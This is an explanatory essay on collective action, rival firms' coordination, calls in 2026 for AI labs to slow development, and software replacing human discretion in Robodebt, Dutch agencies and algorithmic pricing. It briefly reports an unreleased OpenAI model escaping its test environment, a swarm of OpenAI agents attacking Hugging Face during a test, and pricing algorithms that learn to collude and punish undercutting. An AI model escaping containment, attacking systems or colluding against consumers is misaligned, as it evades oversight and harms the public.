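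Shareholders can challenge a company's lobbying to some extent. At the meeting where Engine No. 1 won seats on Exxon's board, they also approved proposals asking the company to report on its lobbying, including on climate. But a report doesn't stop a company from lobbying, and shareholders who want higher profits may welcome evidence that the lobbying works.

Legislators can also reduce the opposition by changing who pays. Under the 1990 law, power companies received nearly all their sulphur allowances free. They lobbied hard over how many each would get, but they had less reason to fight the cap itself. They still had an incentive to cut emissions, because they could sell any allowances they didn't use. The public lost the money the government could have raised by auctioning the allowances.

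## How staff and rival firms coordinate a change of course

The 200 employees of the dye works have no vote at its shareholders' meeting and no say over the town's taxes, but the works can't dye cloth without them. Suppose they all want the filter and somebody starts a petition. Each employee values a clean river at £100. Each signature adds half a percentage point to the chance that the board will agree, but costs the signer £5 in lost overtime because it annoys the foreman.

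If everyone signs, the works installs the filter and each employee is £95 better off. But each employee's own signature is worth only 50p to them, so they do better to keep their £5 and leave the petition to their colleagues. As a result nobody signs, although each signature would have been worth £100 to the staff as a whole. The economist Mancur Olson described this free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that large groups usually fail to act on a shared interest unless somebody forces members to contribute or gives contributors a reward that others don't get, as unions do when they offer insurance to members only. Small groups manage better. If the works had ten employees and each signature moved the chance by ten points, signing would be worth £10 to each employee and everyone would sign.

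People do sign petitions in large companies, often because they think it is right or would be ashamed not to. Olson's theory can count a clear conscience as a reward that only signers get, but it then predicts much less, because nobody can tell in advance how much each person values a clear conscience.

### One person's threshold

Fear also keeps people from signing, but it lessens as more people sign, because a foreman can punish one signer far more easily than a hundred. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes each such person by a threshold, the number of others she has to see join before she will.

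Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody will follow a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, even though the crowds differ only by one point in one person's threshold.

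In general, if *r*(*t*) is the share of the group that has joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share with thresholds of *x* or less, then:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. It is just as sensitive when thresholds follow a bell curve. With an average threshold of 25, about four people out of 100 join if the standard deviation is 12, but practically everyone joins if it is 13.

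Granovetter applied the model to strikes, where he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. The absence of protest is therefore poor evidence that staff are content. An employer may also be able to stop a campaign by promoting or dismissing just the one person who would have signed second. But real groups are probably less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. If someone with a threshold of 2 occasionally joins after only one other person has, they fill the gap left by the missing second signer.

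### Pledges that wait for company

A public list of names helps because everybody can see how many have joined. Conditional pledges, which take effect only when enough people have made them, help more. Suppose the members of Granovetter's second crowd are employees with a letter to sign, and an organiser collects names in private and promises to publish them only if she gets 50. Anyone with a threshold of 49 or less can sign safely, because the letter will never appear with fewer than 49 other names on it. Exactly 50 people have thresholds that low, so she publishes the letter. The person with threshold 50 then signs, followed by the person with threshold 51, and so on until all 100 have signed. Without the organiser's promise, only one person would have signed.

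This deals with fear better than with free riding. If the board will give in to 50 names and 60 people are willing to sign, each of them can still leave the signing to the other 59. Signers also have to trust the organiser not to show the foreman an unfinished list.

### The quarter that tipped a group

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a determined minority has to be before everyone else follows it. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired group members at random and showed each pair a face, and both partners typed a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own partner's choices and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name.

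The researchers then added confederates, who kept using a different name whatever the others did. The five groups with less than 25% confederates all kept the old name, and by the end only 6% of their ordinary members, on average, were using the new one. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and a majority adopted the new name each time. One matched pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate switched. The largest minority that failed was 21%, so the experiment didn't test what happens between 21% and 25%. In a model where people choose whichever name has paid best over their last dozen rounds, the tipping point for large groups is 24.3%.

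A workplace differs from this experiment in several ways that matter to a campaign. The participants only needed to match their partners and had no reason to care which name won, whereas a board that installs the filter pays £30 a day for it. An employer can dismiss staff who campaign, but nobody could dismiss the confederates. The new name spread because ordinary members adopted it themselves, while employees who agree about a filter still need the directors to buy one. Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% figure to be universal. Their result probably applies best to habits that staff control, such as whether dyers report each other's spills.

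Centola also said in Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that a minority of 24% sees very little effect, so campaigners may give up just short of success. His experiment supports this, but campaigners who see little effect can't tell whether they are close to success or getting nowhere.

### Two campaigns at AI companies

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff protested after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

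| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000, under 5% of the parent company's staff | More than 700 out of about 770 |
| Demands | Cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology | Reinstate Altman and replace the board |
| Leverage | Bad publicity, about a dozen resignations and the risk of more | A threat to leave for Microsoft, which had offered all of them jobs |
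| Outcome | Google let the contract lapse in 2019 and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons | Altman returned within five days, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board |

Google's protesters made up far less than a quarter of its staff. They succeeded because giving up the contract would cost Google less than losing the engineers who objected. The contract was small, reportedly worth at least $9 million at first, while the engineers were expensive to replace and had many other employers to choose from.

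OpenAI's employees made a far larger threat at far less risk to each signer. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so nobody who left would be out of work or alone. They also had a lot of money at stake, because the company was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Once nine in ten employees had signed, those who hadn't stood out, so some of the last signatures may be weak evidence of what the signers wanted.

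Neither campaign clearly gave its company a new goal. The Google protest ended the company's work on Maven and produced a written promise about weapons. But other contractors carried on with Maven, and Google removed the promise from its principles in February 2025. In 2024 it had dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government, which must have raised the remaining employees' thresholds for joining a protest. The OpenAI letter changed who was in charge but not the charity's stated mission. The staff used their leverage to keep the company on its existing course, against directors who had the legal authority to change it. Both campaigns relied on employees whom the company could not easily do without.

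### Two works on one river

Rival firms are a small group, which should help them coordinate, but each can gain at the others' expense. Suppose a second dye works opens on the river and both need clean water for rinsing. Each makes £160 a day before any damage. A filter costs £30 a day, and a works that dumps its dye spoils £20 of its own cloth and £20 of its rival's each day. In each box, the first figure is the old works' daily profit and the second is its rival's.

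| | Rival filters | Rival dumps |
|---|---|---|
| Old works filters | £130, £130 | £110, £140 |
| Old works dumps | £140, £110 | £120, £120 |

Both firms would rather filter together than dump together. But each makes £10 more by dumping, whatever the other does, so both dump and make £120. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The two works may still keep an agreement if they expect to be neighbours for a long time. Suppose each filters as long as the other does and goes back to dumping for good once it catches the other cheating. A cheat gains £10 a day until the rival finds out and loses £10 a day from then on. If *v* is what £1 received on the day of discovery is worth to the cheat now, cheating doesn't pay when:

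10*v* ≥ 10(1 − *v*), or *v* ≥ ½

The agreement is therefore safer when cheating is discovered quickly. It fails if one factory expects to drive the other out of business before being caught, because profits after discovery then hardly matter to it. If a town fined dumpers more than £10 a day, filtering would be the better choice for both factories, however little they valued future profits.

### A treaty that held and a code that didn't

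The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted CFCs, ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and aerosols. It was a conditional pledge between governments that would take effect only once at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. It also banned members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, so those countries lost customers. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

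DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had opposed American limits that would not bind foreign competitors, but in 1986 it announced its support for international limits. It was working on substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and would sell well only if everyone had to give CFCs up. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. The treaty has also withstood cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported unexpected emissions of one CFC, which others traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions fell soon afterwards. This problem was easier to solve than most of its kind because there were few producers and the substitutes worked.

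The American chemical industry tried to change course without a treaty or a law. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's trade association adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. For many years the association neither required outside inspections nor punished members who ignored the code. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using government records of toxic releases. Members improved more slowly than chemical companies outside the programme. King and Lenox concluded that, without penalties, some companies had joined for the reputation and left the work to other members.

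In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared similar chemical plants and found that those in the Responsible Care programme emitted about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity. Comparing similar plants matters because dirtier firms were more likely to join, though members may still have differed from other companies in ways the records don't show. The programme's code seems to have protected members from criticism without costing them much.

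### What rivals may lawfully agree

The two dye works could hire an inspector and agree on penalties for dumping, but agreeing to dye less cloth would probably break the law. American and European competition laws forbid rivals to agree to fix prices or limit output, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 a society of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, saying that was a question for Congress.

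Antitrust authorities have reason to be suspicious of a pact between AI developers to slow technical progress, because carmakers have coordinated to do the same. In 1969 the US government accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the deal.

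Even a public offer to hold back if rivals do the same can be legally risky. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for describing the terms on which it would end a price war during a conference call with analysts, which the commission treated as an invitation to collude. Companies face much less legal risk if they act alone, publish what they do, or lobby together for a law that binds all of them.

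### The calls to slow AI

AI developers are in much the same position as the two dye works. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus among them that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing alone. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had acted on this logic in February, when it rewrote its safety policy. The old version promised to pause development if safeguards fell behind. Like a dye works that no longer promises to filter while its rival dumps, Anthropic would not pause under the new version unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

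On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Willison later recorded 1,324. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In the letter, quoted at length in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signers say companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

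Unlike the Google and OpenAI letters, the July letter makes no demands of the signers' employers and contains no threats. Signing a letter that your own chief executive has signed is also fairly safe, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people would resign or strike over the issue. The letter may still help the next campaign, because employees who were privately worried now know how many others share their concern.

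In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Amodei was responding to AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and to a test in July during which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. First, each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of the second were legally difficult and would need government support.

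Evaluators come first because rivals who can't see one another cheating have little reason to keep an agreement. Scientists detected the illegal CFCs from thousands of miles away by measuring the atmosphere, but no instrument can detect a company's plans to train a model.

Altman promised to admit evaluators at OpenAI as well. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, posted that Amodei was right. He added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Neither man endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Altman endorsed pacing in general and Musk named no policy.

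Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. If companies delay unsafe models in their own interest, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma and need no agreement. That argument applies to harm that would fall on the developer, such as a scandal over a faulty product, but not to harm that would fall mostly on other people.

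Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI. Without the support of the US and Chinese governments, the second step lacks legal protection and the third lacks its most important partner.

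Other critics distrust the people asking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new rules would burden young companies and protect established ones. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. The history of the carmakers supports the critics' suspicion of private agreements. That history is much weaker evidence against a public law that applies only to the largest developers, although those developers will certainly try to shape the law.

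### What the companies changed

OpenAI changed course before Amodei published his plan. In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki wrote soon afterwards that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. In September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that this hurt its competitive position and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. The pauses did change OpenAI's conduct, but they followed failures it had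 to fix anyway, so they don't show that a company will hold back for the sake of an agreement.

The government had also shown that it could slow a company down without a rival first promising to slow down too. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials examined its capabilities.

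Since mid-October, Anthropic has given six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, employee-like access to new Claude models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises both companies for admitting evaluators but finds that the access falls short of the promise, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Evaluators with limited access can still catch some broken promises, but for an agreement to restrain rivals, they would need to see what each company trains and when, which is what it most wants to hide from competitors.

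Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed a law and listed what Anthropic had already done. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait may get longer. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others would follow.

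These steps set Anthropic back, but less than the headline suggests. Smaller experiments continue, which will make up for part of the delay. Some of the work also benefits Anthropic, since better security makes its models harder to steal. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one Anthropic adopted on its own. This behaviour is consistent with a company that will restrain itself a little alone and much more if its rivals have to follow, but also with one that wants credit for restraint while giving up little.

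Amodei thinks competition can also reward restraint. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If using a filter attracted better staff, worth £15 a day to a dye works, filtering would pay whatever its rival did, and the dilemma would disappear. But the evidence for this effect is Amodei's own account, and job candidates have a reason to praise the employer's principles. The effect also works better for practices that cost little than for a long delay.

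OpenAI published its own essay on the same day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI labs to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI suggests setting the steps partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promises to publish its own progress on that measure. Publishing these results would help rivals check on one another, but the limits are still a proposal.

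Most of the industry had not visibly slowed by early December. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing more powerful models after the September essay. The aggregator Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. It also reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until the company gets better at detecting misuse.

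Amodei now says only a law can ensure that every company complies. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Punto Informatico expects the new Democratic majority in Congress to make some law more likely, but Trump could veto it.

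Until then, the best evidence will be how firms act when restraint puts them at a disadvantage. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. If a rival releases a clearly better model in the meantime and Anthropic still waits, it will have accepted the worst outcome in the table, which its February policy was written to avoid.

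## What happened when agencies and firms let software decide

Staff can change what an organisation does through the way they apply its rules to each case. A benefits clerk may read a vague rule generously, let a deadline slip or persuade a supervisor to make an exception. This room to interpret, delay, soften or refuse an instruction is called discretion. When software handles the cases, clerks lose most of their discretion and the programmers gain some.

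### From the official to the designer

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how software took over decisions in two Dutch agencies. Officials who awarded student grants once knew many of the students and judged each case as they saw fit. They gave one girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. After seeing a student arrive by car, a head of department decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. After a new law in 1986, they typed the forms into the computer, which printed the decisions. Later, students began to enter the data themselves.

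Software also replaced human judgment in issuing speeding fines. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer issued a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances.

These changes ended decisions based on a student's car. But designers still had to decide what counted as income and which databases to link, and Bovens and Zouridis argue that they were making policy when they did so. For example, the designers of the grants system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. When a designer misreads a rule, the error affects every file, not just one official's, until somebody rewrites the program.

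Appeals also matter more, because a person looks at a case only if the citizen objects. Like the "fire alarm" complaints that legislators rely on to oversee agencies, appeals fail when people don't know that something is wrong or find the paperwork too daunting. Blame is also harder to assign, because the clerk didn't choose the rule, the designer never saw the case, and the minister approved only a summary of the project.

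Keeping a clerk in the process doesn't necessarily prevent errors. Bovens and Zouridis cite a Dutch study by Groothuis and Svensson that found the most errors where software covered only part of a decision, because officials trusted it too much. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which let officials depart from a rule when it produces an unjust result, along with published decision rules and parliamentary checks on the software.

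### A false debt, step by step

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme. The department compared the earnings employers had reported to the tax office with what recipients had declared each fortnight. If a recipient didn't explain a difference, the program divided the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given. It then charged a debt for each fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid.

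Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit due and paid | $0 | $600 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $200 | $200 |

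She declared everything correctly and owes nothing. But averaging makes it look as if she received $400 too much in each of the 13 fortnights without work, so she gets a bill for $5,200. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to $5,720. By the same logic, the department would owe her $200 for each fortnight in work, but she claimed no benefit then, so she gets no credit for it.

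If her employer had reported the exact dates, the average would have been $2,000 over the right six months and she would have had no debt. But employers only had to give the tax year. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide. The law based entitlement on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it.

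### Bad rule or bad software?

Before Robodebt, the department also compared tax records, but staff checked only about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They phoned the recipient and, if that didn't settle it, required the employer to supply pay details. They used averages in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three past years, and recipients had to disprove the debt. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, the aim was to do as many reviews in a week as the department usually did in a year.

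To save money, the department tried to keep people from contacting its staff. It deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters, as the Dutch agency that collected speeding fines had done at first. It asked for evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although it had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of recipients got in touch, so the department had good reason to expect that it would charge most people based on an average.

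Anton van den Hengel, a professor of AI, argued in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt needed more AI, not less* (2023) that Robodebt used no AI and simply applied human decisions on a large scale. The commission agreed that people had made the rule, but it also found that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

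In the 2015 trials, staff handled cases by hand and still charged debts on unconfirmed tax data, so the central mistake didn't depend on the software. The online system also sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Fixing these faults would have left the woman in the example with the same $5,200 bill. Automation mainly increased the number of cases. No department could have paid enough officers to do hundreds of thousands of reviews, and officers who phoned employers would have found that many of the debts were false.

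### Who objected, and what stopped it

Officials raised the legal problem before the robodebt scheme began. In November 2014, David Mason of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, wrote that the method was "flawed" because the law required fortnightly assessment. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* reports that his colleague Murray Kimber warned in January 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. The department's lawyers also had doubts.

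In February 2015, Human Services officials passed on the warning about legislation to ministers. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the legal changes. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging and said, falsely, that the department would assess income the same way as before. Ministers expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years.

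The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* describes how two officials hid the problem. Mark Withnell intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while it was preparing the 2015 submission, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 during its investigation of the scheme. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but each ruling cancelled only the debt of the person who had appealed, and the program kept charging everyone else.

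Robodebt had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but it ran for almost three more years before legal action ended it. In November 2019, lawyers started a class action, the government announced that it would stop basing debts only on averages, and the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful after the government conceded the case. In 2020 the government cancelled all debts that depended on averaging. Because the scheme was designed centrally, one mistake affected hundreds of thousands of people, but changing a single rule could also stop the mistake everywhere, while retraining thousands of clerks would have taken much longer.

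Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Beach, the judge who approved $475 million in further compensation, noted that many documented deaths were connected to the debts. The scheme also cost more than it saved. The royal commission estimated that it saved $406 million of a planned $4.7 billion and cost $971 million, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The government had treated every mismatch in the records as a likely debt, so its savings forecast was a very poor proxy for the money it could lawfully recover.

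Nobody has settled who deserves the blame. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) reported that the judge who approved the first settlement was not convinced the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. The judge said "a stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Beach, who had the commission's evidence, thought the illegality had certainly become clear by 2017. The anti-corruption investigators cleared four of the six people they examined. They didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison welcomed their finding that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct and said they had also cleared him of misleading Cabinet.

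### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, software had a smaller part in a similar scandal. By an early official estimate, the tax authority wrongly treated about 26,000 parents as fraudsters during the 2010s and demanded back their childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that scored applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but couldn't see why they had scored so high.

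The model affected whom officials investigated, but not how much parents had to repay. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid a €200 contribution might have to return the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019, and the law had no hardship clause, the safeguard that Bovens and Zouridis had recommended in 2002. With a fairer model, officials would have investigated different families, but the same repayment demands would have ruined them. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

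### How pricing software learns

Companies use software mostly for decisions they make often and can measure, such as prices. Some of it only follows a rule, as the clerks at the dye works did. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a textbook about flies listed on Amazon for more than $23 million. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times a competitor's, and the competitor's program charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and nobody at either company noticed for days.

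Other programs learn from results. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues studied a method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a number, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for every situation *s* and price *a*. The number estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging *a* in that situation. In their simulations, the situation was the set of prices that all the firms had charged in the previous round. After each round, the program updates its estimate:

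new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *π* is the profit just made, *α* is the weight on new experience and *δ* is the value now of £1 in the next round. The last term is the best estimate for the new situation, *s*′. Suppose the old estimate is £1,000, this round's profit is £60, the best estimate for the next round is £1,000, *α* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.95. The new experience is worth £60 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £1,010, so the estimate rises to £1,001. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. It does this less often as it learns.

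Calvano and colleagues made copies of this program compete with one another. They did not tell the programs to cooperate or give them any way to communicate. Two competing programs typically earned about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over normal competition. If competition would bring in a profit of £100 and a monopoly £150, they would earn about £142.50. The share fell to 64% with three programs and 56% with four.

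High prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its own price in response, which usually made the original cut unprofitable, and both prices climbed back within several rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. A shop that changed its price every hour would take 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds, though a company could train its software in a simulation first. The result also depends on the programs' design. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022) that prices stay much closer to the competitive level when programs also learn from the profits other prices would have earned.

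### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real market. German petrol stations have to report every price change to the authorities, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. The records don't show which stations bought it, so the researchers inferred this from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals.

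An earlier version of the paper, from 2020, gave these estimates:

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station | No increase |
| Two stations, one uses the software | No increase |
| Two stations, both use the software | About 28% higher |
| All software users with local competitors | About 9% higher on average |

The published version found the same pattern, including in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three had the software. In markets with two stations, margins began to rise about a year after both had adopted it. The programs may have slowly learned not to undercut each other, or managers may have slowly learned how to use the software. Stations that adopted it may also have been changing in other ways, so the researchers relied on whether the brand's headquarters had adopted it rather than on the local station's choice.

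### Does software make a firm a better maximiser?

The software did not raise margins at stations without competitors, where pricing is simplest and correcting managers' mistakes should have raised them. Those managers were either pricing well already or making mistakes that the software failed to fix. The gains came from weaker competition, at stations that had competitors. After those stations bought the software, a model of a single monopolist would have predicted their prices better than before, and a textbook model of firms that each do the best they can against their rivals would have predicted them less well.

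The rental market offers better evidence that firms maximise profit. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared American buildings with and without pricing software in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2023). Managers with the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps, whereas the supermarket chains barely adjusted prices to local conditions. But Calder-Wang and Kim also found signs of coordination, and estimated that it added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected flat.

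More calculation can also produce bigger mistakes. The property company Zillow used a pricing model to buy thousands of houses, and in 2021 it admitted that it had paid too much for them. It wrote off more than $300 million in a single quarter and closed its house-buying business. A human buyer's mistake would have been limited to one house, but Zillow repeated the same kind of mistake across the country before it stopped. Software seems to bring a firm closest to maximum profit where results arrive quickly and conditions keep repeating, as they do at a petrol station.

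### The law on rent-setting software

When programs learn not to undercut each other, as Calvano's did, there is no agreement between rivals for an American court to find, and high prices alone are generally legal. Prosecutors have had more success where competitors share a supplier.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to large landlords. In 2024 the Department of Justice sued the company, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords to push rents up. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed not to use competitors' private data when recommending current rents, and to train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no damages to the government. Under these terms, landlords may still use the software, and the software may still use public information.

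A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bans software that recommends rents by combining data from several landlords, even if the data is public. RealPage has challenged it in court. Since January 2026, California has banned the use of shared pricing software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and has also banned coercing businesses into following the software's recommendations. In August 2025, before either law took effect, a federal appeals court ruled that hotels in Las Vegas had not broken antitrust law merely by each buying the same pricing software. Those hotels had not pooled their confidential data.

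### How much organisations now delegate

RealPage argued in its defence that landlords make the final decision and reject many of its recommendations. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* similarly distinguishes between software that decides, software that recommends a decision to an official, and software that only gathers facts or guides the official through the rules. Most surveys measure only whether an organisation uses AI at all. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. In those figures, a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that lets AI set all its prices.

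The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024. In 55% of the firms' uses of AI, the software made at least some decisions automatically, but it was fully autonomous in only 2%. These are percentages of systems rather than decisions, so an autonomous system that approves a million card payments counts the same as one that sorts a few letters.

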